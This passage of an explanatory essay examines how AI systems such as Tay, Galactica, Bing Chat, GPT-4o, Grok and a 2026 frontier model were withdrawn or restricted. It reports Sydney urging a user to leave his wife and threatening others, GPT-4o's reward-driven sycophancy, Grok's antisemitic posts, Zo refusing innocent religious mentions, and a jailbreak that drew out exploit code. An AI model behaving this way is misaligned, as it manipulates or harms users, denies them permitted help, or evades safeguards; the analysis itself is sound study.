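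At least one complete Galactica article seems to have survived. A page on NYU's computer science site, apparently saved Galactica output judging by its file name, is written as an encyclopedia entry on Gravity Probe B, a NASA experiment that tested Einstein's theory of gravity. The entry includes a warning not to confuse the experiment with Gravity Probe B, "a similar but independent experiment". Readers who know where the page came from will find this funny, but a search engine may lead others to it without that context.

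### Galactica's weights

Meta could shut down the Galactica demo because it hosted the service, but it could not recall the copies of the model's weights it had already released.

On launch day, Papers with Code opened a GitHub page for the software that runs Galactica. An early version of the page's description, which still advertised the demo, lists all five model sizes and gives commands for installing the software and loading a model. Ecosyste.ms records the software's licence as Apache 2.0, which allows commercial use. The weights had a separate Creative Commons licence, CC BY-NC 4.0, which lets people copy, change and share them for non-commercial purposes.

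Creative Commons licences are also irrevocable. Meta can stop distributing the weights, but anyone who already has them may keep using them as long as they follow the licence's terms. Meta had therefore given up both the legal and the technical means of recalling the model.

The notice of 17 November described the Galactica models as "available for researchers". *Meta Halts Academic Paper Generator AI Demo After 3 Days* took this to mean researchers who got in touch and asked, but in practice nobody had to ask. Twelve days after the closure, The Conversation described the model's code as still available for anyone to use. On 2 December, Better Programming published *How To Run Meta’s New AI System ‘Galactica’ in a Python Environment* (2022), a guide to testing "the controversial AI that was shut down after only two days".

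Meta does not seem to have ever removed the weights. A contributor added the largest model to Hugging Face on 16 November, the day before the demo closed. The edit history of the model's description there shows no sign of a removal, though it might not record a short interruption in access to the files. In late July 2026, Hugging Face still offered the model under the same non-commercial licence and counted 701 downloads in the previous month. One person can download a model several times, so there were probably fewer users than downloads. Papers with Code's software package was also still available that month.

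Other sites offer parts of the Galactica family too. In May 2026 Microsoft Azure's model catalogue included the smallest version, *facebook-galactica-125m*, so Microsoft was helping to distribute a model from Meta's withdrawn demo. In February 2023 a Hugging Face user had uploaded two models named galactica-base and galactica-mini, which are probably copies of Meta's. If Meta deleted its own files, people could still use such copies, at least for the smaller sizes.

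The weights also let other people put Galactica on the web. A Hugging Face employee created a separate demo on the company's site on 16 November, while Meta's was still open. Another user built a Hugging Face page around the 1.3-billion-parameter model, and someone duplicated that page there on 21 November, four days after Meta closed its demo. A Towards AI article mentioned that unofficial demos were available.

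By July 2024 the 1.3-billion-parameter demo was showing an error message, and by January 2025 the employee's was too. Nothing suggests that Meta had them closed. Web demos often break when nobody updates the software they depend on, and they stop if nobody provides a computer to run them. On 18 November, Hugging Face had also switched off the box on the largest model's page where visitors could try it. Its staff gave no reason, but it may have been the controversy or the cost of running such a large model. In each case the weights remained available after the service that used them stopped.

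Each copy of the weights has the faults that visitors found in the demo, because Meta closed the demo without changing the model. Papers with Code's own instructions include some examples. When given the chemical structure of glycine, a common amino acid, Galactica produces the name of a different compound, and a note in the instructions marks the answer as wrong. When asked for the mass of an object that accelerates at 3 metres per second squared under a force of 0.6 newtons, it ignores the question and writes a new one. (The answer is 0.2 kilograms.)

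### Models built on Galactica

Researchers have used the weights as a starting point for new models. Training from these weights instead of random ones saves much of the computation needed to teach a model scientific language. Galactica has been especially useful in chemistry, probably because Meta had trained it on molecular structures written as text.

- **Geoscience:** *GeoGalactica* (2024) describes how a team gave the 30-billion-parameter model further training on geoscience text, followed by training on sample tasks. Its authors had people compare the result with five general models, including ChatGPT, and reported "impressive competence" in the field. They also planned to release their own training checkpoints.
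- **Chemistry:** OSU NLP Group's *LlaSMol-Galactica-6.7B* adapts the middle-sized model to chemical tasks. The group published it as an adapter, a small set of extra weights that a user adds to Meta's original.
- **Interactions between molecules:** *ModuLM* (2025) presents a toolkit with a choice of seven language models, two of which are Galactica models.
- **Descriptions of molecules:** *Classical structural priors improve neural molecular representations in molecule language models* (2026) reports further training of the 1.3-billion-parameter version to describe molecules in words, with 3,300 examples for the final test.

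If Meta removed its files, new users of the chemistry adapter would need to find another copy of Galactica's original weights, because the adapter is useless without them. A model released with a full set of retrained weights, as GeoGalactica's team intended, would still work. As researchers train more such models, Galactica's release becomes harder to undo, even if nobody still wants the original.

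### Did the surviving weights do harm?

It is unknown whether anyone has used Galactica's surviving weights to do harm. The papers and model pages on its later use describe research and mention no harmful incident, but their authors were writing about their own work and had no reason to investigate what other people did with the model.

Critics had mainly feared false scientific text. In the open letter *What the AI Community Can Learn from the Galactica Incident*, Andrew Ng warned of large-scale fakery. Someone with the weights could produce such text without the demo's word filter, since the sample code Meta published with them just loads the model and prints its output. Closing the demo therefore did little to stop a determined forger with suitable hardware. It did more to protect casual visitors, who had only a browser and might have believed what they read.

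Researchers have used Galactica to produce fake papers, but to help detect such papers. *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (2026) uses 8,000 introductions to scientific papers written by people and 8,000 generated by five programs, including Galactica. Each text is correctly labeled as human-written or machine-written, so the collection can be used to test software that tries to tell the two apart.

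Any harm from Galactica's weights would be hard to trace, because an invented article contains no reliable sign of which model wrote it. ChatGPT came out less than two weeks after Galactica's demo closed, giving forgers a free tool that was much easier to use than downloaded weights. VentureBeat cited an estimate that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users within two months. Galactica's weights have therefore probably added little to the amount of false science in circulation, but this is a judgement about which tool people would choose, and nobody has measured it.

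### What the systems learned and what the companies kept

Microsoft could have reversed anything Tay learned from abusive users by deleting the stored phrases or restoring an earlier version of the software. It is not known whether it did so, or how much Tay had learned. Fortune noted that Tay was not racist or misogynistic when it came back on 30 March. This is weak evidence that Microsoft had cleaned Tay's memory or improved its filters, because Tay spent most of that brief return repeating one sentence.

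Galactica had nothing to unlearn, so a copy downloaded after the closure was no worse for visitors' jokes and abuse.

Both companies also received whatever people typed, and both had hoped to learn from it. Ending public access does not by itself delete those records, and neither company is known to have explained what happened to them. This hardly matters for most visitors, but a scientist may have disclosed an unpublished idea to Meta by typing it into Galactica's demo.

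User records are among the few things a company may want to keep from a failed launch. Microsoft could use Tay's conversations to build better defences against trolls, and Meta could use even two days of Galactica queries to learn what scientists wanted from a model. Deleting the data would protect users' privacy but prevent the companies from learning from it.

### Reputation

Both companies recovered, but withdrawing the systems did not erase what had happened. Microsoft released another chatbot, Zo, in December 2016, less than nine months after Tay. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, later said that Tay had greatly influenced the company's approach to AI. But journalists still brought Tay up more than six years after its release, when Galactica failed.

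Meta recovered in large part because ChatGPT also invented facts and people got used to the problem. A year after the demo closed, Joelle Pineau told VentureBeat that hallucinations which had surprised people in 2022 would hardly be news any more. She called Galactica "a good model" and said that many people still asked her for it. They could already download it, so they may have wanted the demo back or permission for commercial use. By then Meta had also won over many AI researchers with Llama, although someone had leaked its weights within about a week of its release.

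Shutting down Tay also did not stop others from using its name and profile picture. Gab, a social network popular with the far right, has launched several chatbots, including one called Tay that has the same profile picture as Microsoft's. Gab would not have needed Microsoft's software to do this, and people may mistake its Tay for the original.

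## Would a more cautious launch have prevented the failures?

A more cautious launch would probably have prevented most of the damage from Tay, because Microsoft could have found and removed the "repeat after me" feature beforehand. Caution would have helped Galactica less. Meta could have kept false articles away from people likely to believe them, but in 2022 nobody knew how to stop a language model from writing such articles.

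Both companies took precautions before launch. Microsoft ran user studies and stress tests on Tay, and Meta put four disclaimers and a word filter on Galactica's demo. The table shows what other precautions, or better versions of these, would probably have done.

| Precaution | Tay | Galactica |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile testing before launch | Could have found the echo | Would have found the false and racist articles, but no cure for the false ones |
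| Small first audience | Tried, apparently with friendly users | Would have found invented references quickly |
| Private replies | Would have taken away the trolls' audience | Already in place |
| No learning from unreviewed users | Would have stopped any poisoning, but not dictation | Irrelevant, since training had ended |
| Limit on conversation length | Little use | Little use |
| Lower temperature or a search step | Irrelevant to dictation | Fewer invented references |
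| Access on request | Would have defeated the purpose of a public chatbot | Would have kept out most casual visitors |

These are judgements about more cautious launches that did not happen. Later launches provide some evidence, but each differed from Tay and Galactica in other ways besides its precautions.

### Hostile testing

In hostile testing, often called red-teaming, a developer has people try to make a system fail before its public release. Whether this would have exposed Tay's weakness to requests to repeat a phrase would have depended on how the testers worked. Chatbot developers had known about such requests since at least 2001, so a tester with a list of tricks from older chatbots would probably have tried one within the first hour. A tester who only insulted Tay might have missed the weakness, as 4chan's users did for almost six hours.

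Testing more reliably catches failures that occur at random. If one hostile message in 500 gets an offensive reply, ten testers who send 200 messages each have a 98 percent chance of seeing at least one.

A test with no failures does not rule out many failures after launch. If a test of n exchanges produces no failures, a common rule of thumb puts the highest plausible failure rate at about 3/n, because at that rate only one test in 20 would produce none. After 1,000 clean exchanges, the true rate could still be 0.3 percent, or 288 of Tay's 96,000 tweets. This estimate holds only if the testers behave like the later public.

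Galactica's faults were much easier to find, but they might not have surprised the team. In remarks Willison reproduced, Ross Taylor wrote that his colleagues had known what the criticisms might be but "lost sight of the obvious" under their workload. He also told Lambert they had known that the community might not be ready for such a model, especially one with Meta's name on it. A test would have shown them how bad the articles were, but it would have changed the outcome only if someone at Meta had then delayed the demo or advertised it more modestly.

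### A small first audience

Microsoft first tried Tay on a small audience. Peter Lee wrote in his apology, as copied in the AI Incident Database, that the team "got comfortable with how Tay was interacting with users" before the wider launch. This resembles a staged release, in which a developer opens a system to a small group and admits more people only after checking the results. But comfort is a vague standard, and a team will reach it sooner when the test users are friendly than when they are hostile.

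Microsoft was more careful seven years after Tay. On 7 February 2023 it began letting people from a waiting list use Bing Chat, a chatbot attached to its search engine and built on an OpenAI model. Just over a week later, Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* described tests with "a select set of people in over 169 countries".

The waiting list did not keep Bing Chat's failures out of the news, because journalists were among the early users. On 14 February Kevin Roose of the *New York Times* talked to the chatbot for two hours. It called itself Sydney, said it loved him and urged him to leave his wife. It threatened other early users.

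Microsoft may have had a warning months earlier. Fortune (2023) reported that on 23 November 2022 a user in India complained on the company's support forum that a Microsoft chatbot named Sydney had written "you are irrelevant and doomed". Fortune could not confirm that the replies were genuine, but noted that they resembled those Roose and others received. Microsoft said that Sydney was an old code name for a chat feature it had begun testing in India in late 2020.

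Semafor's *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot ‘Sydney’* quoted Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Bing, as saying that a year of use in several markets had produced "literally zero negative feedback" of that kind. He later conceded that his staff seemed to have overlooked some complaints.

Releasing a system to a small audience first protects against failures only if someone reads that audience's reports. Microsoft said the Indian tests used earlier models, so the tests could not have predicted everything about the 2023 version. But they seem to have produced a relevant complaint on the company's own forum 11 weeks before the launch.

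If Meta had limited the Galactica demo to a few hundred invited scientists, they would have found invented references about as fast as the public did and sent the kind of queries Taylor's team wanted to collect. Some would no doubt have posted the worst results on Twitter, but the people least able to spot an error would not have had access to the demo.

### Private replies and reviewed learning

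Microsoft took several precautions with Zo, its next English-language chatbot. It launched Zo in December 2016 only on the messaging app Kik, where conversations were private. eWeek's *Microsoft Gives Social AI Chatbots Another Try With Zo* (2016) contrasted the single-app launch with Tay's launch on several services at once.

Many people used Zo without a scandal on Tay's scale. Microsoft reported that month that the chatbot had already talked to more than 100,000 people in the United States, one of them for almost ten hours. In 2017 the company told BuzzFeed News that it had seen no coordinated attempt to corrupt Zo.

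BuzzFeed News reported that Zo used the same underlying technology as Tay, though Microsoft called Zo's version more evolved. If the two were similar, Zo's record supports the view that Tay's public setting caused much of its trouble. But Microsoft also gave Zo stricter filters, so the comparison can't show how much of the trouble came from the setting.

Private replies would not have helped Meta, because Galactica's replies were already private. People shared its articles because the articles were absurd or because they wanted to warn others.

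Another safeguard is human review of what a chatbot learns. Quartz's *Microsoft’s politically correct chatbot is even worse than its racist one* (2018) reported that bots on Pandorabots, a chatbot-building platform, can remember details within one conversation, but a human supervisor must approve anything they learn before they use it with other people. Lauren Kunze, the company's chief executive, said trolls had organised on 4chan several times to corrupt the company's chatbot Mitsuku and had failed.

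That is the company's own account, but the attack it describes is close to a repeat of the one on Tay, under a different rule. Reviewing what a bot may keep is also far less work than reviewing every message before it goes out. If the supervisor has no time to read a new phrase, the bot can keep talking without it.

With such a rule, nothing that Tay picked up from trolls could have reached strangers unreviewed. Users could still have dictated tweets.

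### Blocked subjects

Microsoft also programmed Zo to avoid politics and religion. At the launch, Bloomberg's *Microsoft's New Chatbot Zo Won't Talk Politics or Racism* reported that Zo would not discuss Brexit or Black Lives Matter. When asked whether Hillary Clinton was a crook, it replied that politics was "something you're not supposed to casually discuss". When the reporter asked it for a topic after four refusals, Zo suggested who invented the first pickle.

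The blocks did not always work. In July 2017, Zo called the Quran "very violent" in its fourth message to a BuzzFeed News reporter, who had asked about healthcare. A filter that checked only users' messages would have found little to block in that question. Zo also produced an opinion on Osama bin Laden's capture when the reporter sent only bin Laden's name. Microsoft said such replies were rare and that it had acted to prevent them, and it kept Zo running.

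Zo also turned away people who had done nothing wrong. A Quartz writer who tested it for more than a year found that it replied sympathetically to "I get bullied sometimes". When she added "for being Muslim", Zo said it had no interest in chatting about religion. It rebuffed a remark that a song had played at her bar mitzvah, but responded cheerfully to a mention of church on Sunday. If she persisted with a blocked subject, it ended the conversation with "like im better than u bye".

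Microsoft had designed Zo for teenagers, who would probably mention a bar mitzvah for innocent reasons. After Quartz contacted the company, Zo responded somewhat less abruptly to a few of the words. Microsoft shut down the last version of Zo in September 2019, almost three years after the chatbot's launch.

Galactica's filter was also both too loose and too strict. It let bomb instructions through but returned nothing for "AIDS". Taylor told Lambert that blocking words was "not a win-win situation".

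### Limits on use

In its first-week post, Microsoft traced Bing Chat's strange behaviour to long conversations. The company wrote that after 15 or more questions, the chatbot could become repetitive or reply in a tone its designers had not intended. It explained that a long session could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model tended to reply in the tone of the user's messages.

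Both reasons fit the way a language model writes, since an hour of talk about secret desires makes more such talk likely.

On 17 February, ten days after launching the new Bing, Microsoft limited users to five chat turns per session and 50 per day, where a turn is one question and its reply. It announced the limits in a second post headed *The new Bing & Edge*. After five turns the user had to start a new topic, which cleared the earlier text so that it couldn't influence the next answers.

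Some users protested on social media. Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further* reported that Microsoft soon allowed six turns per session and 60 per day, and promised to bring back longer chats. The company raised the daily limit to 100 on 24 February. On 8 March, according to Digital Trends (2023), it raised the limits to ten turns per session and 120 per day. Sessions still ended before the 15 questions at which Microsoft had noticed trouble.

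The cap on conversation length made little difference to most users. Microsoft's data showed that the vast majority found their answers within five turns, and only about one percent of conversations had 50 or more messages. Microsoft could cut off the conversations that embarrassed it and still offer a useful search tool, which is presumably one reason it did not withdraw Bing Chat. The cap did not change the model, though, and some users still brought back the Sydney persona with special prompts.

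A cap on conversation length would hardly have helped with Tay or Galactica. Users could dictate a tweet to Tay in two messages, and Galactica wrote its article on crushed glass after a single prompt. Microsoft was lucky that Bing Chat's most disturbing replies tended to come late in a conversation, because it could change session length in a day. Tay's nearest equivalent was the echo, which Microsoft could have turned off. Galactica had no comparable feature to turn off, because visitors got good and bad articles by typing the same kind of title.

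### A search step for references

Bing Chat also provides some evidence on how much a search step would have helped Galactica. Galactica generated references from its weights alone, and the demo's temperature setting made wrong ones more likely. Bing Chat could search the web first and give the model text from the results, which Microsoft calls "grounding data".

According to Microsoft's first-week post, users rated the citations well, and the links made it easier to check facts. But Bing Chat had made mistakes with financial reports when Microsoft demonstrated it to journalists. The company planned to give the model four times as much grounding data for questions about figures in such reports. It was also considering a control that would let users choose between precision and creativity.

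A search step would probably have prevented most of Galactica's references to nonexistent papers. The sentences around its references could still have been false, because a model can misstate a document even when the software gives it the text.

Greater accuracy would also have made Galactica less distinctive. Taylor told Lambert that a language model trades some closeness to its sources for synthesis and creativity, whereas facts come first in a search engine. A lower temperature and a search step both make a language model more like a search engine. This clearly improves references, but Taylor's team had wanted Galactica to do something search engines could not.

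### Access on request

When Meta released Llama on 24 February 2023, it required researchers to apply through a form. Yann LeCun attributed this requirement to Galactica's reception. In a reply that VentureBeat quoted, he complained that critics had "told us this was going to destroy the fabric of society".

LeCun's lesson was about protecting Meta from its critics, while Joelle Pineau described one about protecting users. She told VentureBeat that Meta would now "manage the release" and that it had learned to publish a guide to responsible use. The form suited LeCun's purpose better than hers because it reduced the number of people who could post embarrassing output but did not make the output more accurate.

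About a week after the release, someone leaked Llama's weights by posting a download link on 4chan, where the instructions for abusing Tay had spread in 2016. Files are hard to protect once many people have them. If a company approves 1,000 applicants and each has a one in 500 chance of passing on a copy, the probability that none does is about 14 percent.

Access on request would have worked better for Galactica's demo than for Llama's weights, because Meta could have closed any demo account at any time. The team could still have collected scientists' questions, and most of the people Pineau feared the model would mislead would never have seen it. Offering Galactica's weights for open download on the same day would have partly undermined these restrictions.

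Meta loosened its restrictions in July 2023, less than five months after the leak, by releasing Llama 2 for commercial use.

### Why did ChatGPT stay online?

OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the public on 30 November 2022, 13 days after Meta closed the Galactica demo. ChatGPT also invented facts and stated them confidently, but OpenAI kept it online. A year later it had 100 million weekly users, according to VentureBeat. Neither restricted access nor a search step explains the difference, because the public could sign up without applying as researchers and ChatGPT had no search step at first.

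One difference was that OpenAI had further trained ChatGPT with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a model's answers and training makes the kinds they prefer more likely. This can teach a model to object when someone asks about the benefits of eating crushed glass, which Galactica had little chance to learn from research papers. The training probably prevented many absurd and racist articles like those that embarrassed Meta, but it did not stop ChatGPT from making things up.

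Taylor told Lambert that he did not think a better model than Galactica "would have helped things at all", and that he was not sure human feedback would have either, given Meta's reputation at the time. He thought the breakthrough was always going to come from a company with "less reputational baggage".

Distrust of Meta probably did make the criticism harsher, but it can't be the whole explanation. Meta had kept BlenderBot 3 online through bad press three months before Galactica. Microsoft kept Bing Chat open despite its history with Tay, although by then ChatGPT had made such systems more familiar to the public. Taylor's explanation also shifts some of the blame from his demo to its audience, though he has freely criticised his own team elsewhere.

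Taylor thought ChatGPT owed much of its success to its chat format rather than to the model's abilities, though he said there were several causes. In a chat, a user who doubts an answer can question it straight away. Galactica instead produced a finished document with headings and references, a format readers associate with work someone has checked.

OpenAI also made more modest claims than Meta. VentureBeat noted that OpenAI, in its announcement, made very clear that ChatGPT tends to write plausible but wrong answers and called the problem "challenging" to fix. Meta had warned its visitors too, so a warning alone can't explain the difference. But ChatGPT's false answers were what OpenAI had told people to expect, whereas Galactica's contradicted Meta's offer to summarise literature and write encyclopedia articles.

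Pineau told VentureBeat that Galactica hallucinated less than other models because of its scientific training. If she was right, and if those models included ChatGPT, accuracy can't explain why the public treated Galactica and ChatGPT so differently. The article doesn't give a measurement or name the other models.

The form of the output and the claims made for it probably mattered most. BlenderBot 3, Bing Chat and ChatGPT, from three different companies, all gave bad replies in conversation but stayed online. Of the four systems, only Galactica wrote reference articles for scientists. Four cases are too few to be sure, and the companies also had different reasons to keep their systems online. Taylor told Lambert that language models were not a company priority at Meta before ChatGPT, so his team may have had little internal support when Galactica was criticized.

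### What caution costs

Microsoft and Taylor's team both wanted to learn what a large public would do, and a closed test can't fully show that. Microsoft gave the same reason for testing Bing Chat in public, writing that the work "can't be done solely in the lab". The company hadn't fully foreseen that people would use a search chatbot for social entertainment. Some users talked to it for two hours, which a tester working through a list of search questions would have had little reason to do.

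Caution also takes time. Taylor told Lambert that his team wanted to be first, although it had eight people at most and OpenAI had perhaps 200. They saw the demo as a fast way to catch up. He now thinks the team took much more risk than it should have, but believes the launch could have gone well with better luck. He also noted that Meta later did well by coming second with Llama, which wasn't the most advanced model.

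A developer can learn more from a cautious launch than from a risky one if caution lets the system stay online. Galactica's risky launch produced little of the information the team wanted, because it got only two days of queries and many of those were jokes. Zo, Tay's successor, was far more restricted, but Microsoft told Quartz in 2018 that the team was working with over 100 million conversations.

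A developer's restrictions still limit what it can learn. Microsoft could learn a great deal about small talk from Zo's conversations, but little about how a chatbot should answer a Muslim teenager who mentions bullying.

### A staged release in 2026

When OpenAI released its flagship model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it restricted who could use the model and what the model would do. OpenAI announced in its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, that access would begin on 3 September with a limited set of organisations, and that paying ChatGPT users and outside developers would follow "over the coming days".

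Two days before the release, OpenAI had said Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cyber capabilities under the company's safety rules. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* that only a small group of testers would get the full capabilities. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

A first stage of a few days leaves little time to find and fix faults before the audience grows. The restriction on cyber requests is the more substantial precaution because it stays in force after the public gets access. OpenAI plans to relax it for some users through its Daybreak programme.

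## Which AI systems are harder to withdraw than Tay and Galactica?

An AI system is harder to withdraw than Tay or Galactica if people pay for it, if other companies have built services on it, or if it can act on other people's computers. Tay and the Galactica demo were free experiments that produced only text, and neither was open for more than three days. Microsoft and Meta lost no sales by shutting them down, and no business is known to have stopped working as a result.

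An AI system can be harder to withdraw because removing it causes more disruption or because removing it undoes less of the harm. A company may upset millions of customers by removing a system and still repair most of the damage. Harm may also remain after a company switches off a system that nobody depends on. Several cases from 2025 and 2026 lack one or more of the conditions that made Tay and Galactica easy to withdraw.

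### A flattering update to ChatGPT

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) called the updated model sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

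OpenAI needed about five days to launch the update and remove it:

- Thursday 24 April: OpenAI starts sending the update to users, and finishes the next day.
- Sunday 27 April: after a weekend of monitoring, staff conclude that the model is not behaving as intended. Late that night they change its system prompt, the instructions that the software places before every conversation.
- Monday 28 April: OpenAI starts putting the previous version back, which takes around 24 hours.
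- Tuesday 29 April: the company publishes a first explanation. The longer one follows on 2 May.

OpenAI wrote that it noticed the fault from usage data and internal signals, including user feedback. VentureBeat (2025) reported that widespread complaints came before the rollback, including some about the model supporting delusions and destructive ideas. Some of those users were no doubt testing it with silly ideas, as Galactica's visitors had done. But the fault also affected people who simply asked for advice, so users could find it without trying to make the model fail.

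OpenAI's tests before the launch had mostly looked good. The company had also run an A/B test, giving the new version to a small group of users and comparing their reactions with other people's, and those users seemed to like it. Some of the expert staff who tried the model by hand said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI required before a launch measured sycophancy. The company trusted the good results over its testers' vague unease.

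The A/B test was a poor way to find this fault because it measured approval, and people often approve of flattery. Unlike Microsoft with Tay, OpenAI had tested its update on the right people, but their ratings made the fault look like an improvement.

User approval had probably also helped cause the fault. OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models using several reward signals, which are measures of a good answer. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

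Suppose, using invented numbers, that a frank answer scores 0.9 on the main signal and 0.5 for user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. The frank answer scores higher on the main signal alone, but if both signals count equally, the flattering answer leads by 0.75 to 0.70, and training makes the model more flattering. This happens once approval makes up more than about 43 percent of the total weight. A team can exceed that share by combining several changes that each looked harmless in separate tests.

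OpenAI could remove the update fairly easily because it had an earlier version to restore. People could use ChatGPT throughout, whereas Microsoft and Meta had no older version of Tay or Galactica to offer. OpenAI could also reduce the problem within hours by editing the system prompt while it prepared the full rollback.

The rollback could not undo what people had already done on the model's advice. OpenAI acknowledged that many people were now using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen much less of a year earlier. Restoring the older model did not help anyone who had quarrelled with a relative after an encouraging reply. OpenAI gave no estimate of how many people had acted on such replies.

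### Users who wanted GPT-4o back

In August 2025 OpenAI launched a new model, GPT-5, and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. This time the company was replacing an old product rather than withdrawing a faulty one, but it reversed the decision faster than it had changed course in April. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* reported that the reversal came within 24 hours because of overwhelming requests from paying customers. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reported that the model came back for paying subscribers and that some users had grown attached to it.

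OpenAI (2026) later gave two reasons for restoring GPT-4o. Some subscribers needed more time to move work such as generating creative ideas to another model, and others preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style. A more capable replacement didn't satisfy the second group. The Decoder described GPT-4o's style as people-pleasing, so part of what these users missed may have been a milder form of the behaviour that OpenAI had rolled back in April.

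OpenAI prepared the next removal more carefully. It changed GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in response to the complaints, and let users choose a friendlier tone. On 29 January 2026 it announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, giving users 15 days' notice. It justified the decision by saying that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

That figure probably understates how many people cared about GPT-4o. If the model was still reserved for paying subscribers and OpenAI counted all users, most of the people counted could not have chosen it. Even 0.1 percent is 100,000 people for every 100 million who use ChatGPT in a day.

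OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* confirmed that developers would keep access to GPT-4o through the API, the connection through which other companies' software uses OpenAI's models. Developers therefore did not have to replace the model in working products at two weeks' notice. A person in a chat can ask a newer model the same question, but a developer may first have to check that the new model's answers still suit the product.

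GPT-4o had been in ChatGPT for about 15 months when OpenAI first removed it, so people had had time to build habits around it. Its admirers also couldn't run it themselves, because OpenAI had never released the weights. Some people had protested Tay's removal too, and Joelle Pineau said many had asked her for Galactica, but nobody had used either for more than a few days.

### Grok's antisemitic posts

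The closest later parallel to Tay is Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok answers people both privately and publicly on X, formerly Twitter. In July 2025, its public account praised Adolf Hitler and repeated antisemitic conspiracy theories in response to users' prompts, Storyboard18 reported in *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content*.

xAI blamed an update. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes its explanation that on 7 July, at about 11 p.m. Pacific time, a change to the software brought back a set of old instructions by mistake. These affected how Grok interpreted posts by X users. According to Storyboard18, they made it refer directly to those posts, even when they contained extremist views. Extremist posts in the text that Grok was continuing would have made an extremist reply more likely.

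LatestLY reported that xAI also said the faulty code was separate from the language model. If that is right, xAI didn't have to retrain Grok to remove the fault. The explanation resembles one account of Tay, in which the chatbot repeated users' words publicly but wasn't permanently changed by them.

A new instruction may also have contributed to the antisemitic posts, even if xAI is right about the old code. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, wrote that xAI had updated Grok's published instructions over the 4 July weekend, telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". The posts followed within days. The difference matters because xAI had written the new instruction on purpose but had brought back the old ones by accident.

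Musk gave a third explanation on 9 July, writing that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". He put more of the blame on users, as Microsoft did in describing a coordinated attack on Tay. He also admitted a weakness much like Tay's "repeat after me", since a chatbot that complies too readily will write what a hostile user wants. The three explanations are compatible, but the reports don't show how much each factor contributed.

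The faulty code was live in Grok for 16 hours, coincidentally the same length of time usually given for Tay. Tay's figure covers the entire time it was public before the shutdown, while Grok's covers only one bad update to an existing product.

xAI and Microsoft both deleted offensive posts. Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025) quotes a statement from Grok's account, made on the evening of 8 July, that xAI had also acted to block hate speech before Grok posted it. The company then removed the old code, restructured the system and promised to publish Grok's new instructions. That was more than Microsoft disclosed about Tay. Outsiders could read the instructions, though they still had to take xAI's word for what the old code had done.

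xAI also had a cheaper option than a full shutdown. It froze Grok's account on X but let people go on using the chatbot in private. Microsoft could in principle have done the same by taking Tay off Twitter and leaving it on Kik and GroupMe. It had less reason to, because Tay was an experiment and Grok was a product that xAI also sold by subscription.

The pause did not end Grok's disputes with foreign governments. Maginative reported that Grok's remarks about Polish politicians led to a complaint to the European Commission, and that Turkey blocked some of Grok's content after it insulted President Erdogan. Tay embarrassed Microsoft, but no government is known to have blocked it.

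### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released its flagship model, Claude Fable 5, on 9 June 2026. Three days later, it suspended the model for every customer because of a US government order that Anthropic thought was mistaken. The order also covered Claude Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model but fewer safeguards, and which Anthropic had given only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

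The government and the company each made part of the decision. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), an export control directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June. It barred all foreign nationals from using the two models, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it cut off everyone. NDTV's *90 Minutes To Shutdown* reported that the company had about 90 minutes to comply.

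A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department issued the order, according to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. The article called the order the first known US use of export controls against a particular frontier AI model. As far as is known, nobody ordered Microsoft to withdraw Tay or Meta to withdraw Galactica.

Researchers at Amazon had prompted the order. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explained that they had found a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, and used it to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities. According to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*, Amazon reportedly told Anthropic first, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly discussed the issue with US officials.

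Anthropic argued that the finding didn't justify a recall. It found in tests that many less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities. It also thought that no developer could make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

The comparison with other models is a strong argument, because suspending one model does little if an attacker can get the same help from another. But Anthropic had a commercial interest in restoring Fable 5, and it said the directive gave no details of the government's concern, so the public heard mostly one side. Anthropic's account also changed slightly. It first described the jailbreak as identifying a few minor vulnerabilities, then later disclosed that the model had also written code showing how one could be exploited. Anthropic added that every model it tested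 could produce the same demonstration.

On 26 June the government approved access to Mythos 5 for some US organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, according to an Anthropic notice quoted by Willison (2026). Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 to users worldwide the next day. The suspension lasted 19 days, according to *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* (McCann, 2026). Customers who used Fable 5 through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services waited longer.

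Fable 5 came back with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that watches for dangerous requests. Anthropic said the classifier stopped the technique in Amazon's report in over 99 percent of cases. It also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming and sent them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so customers got back a slightly more restricted product.

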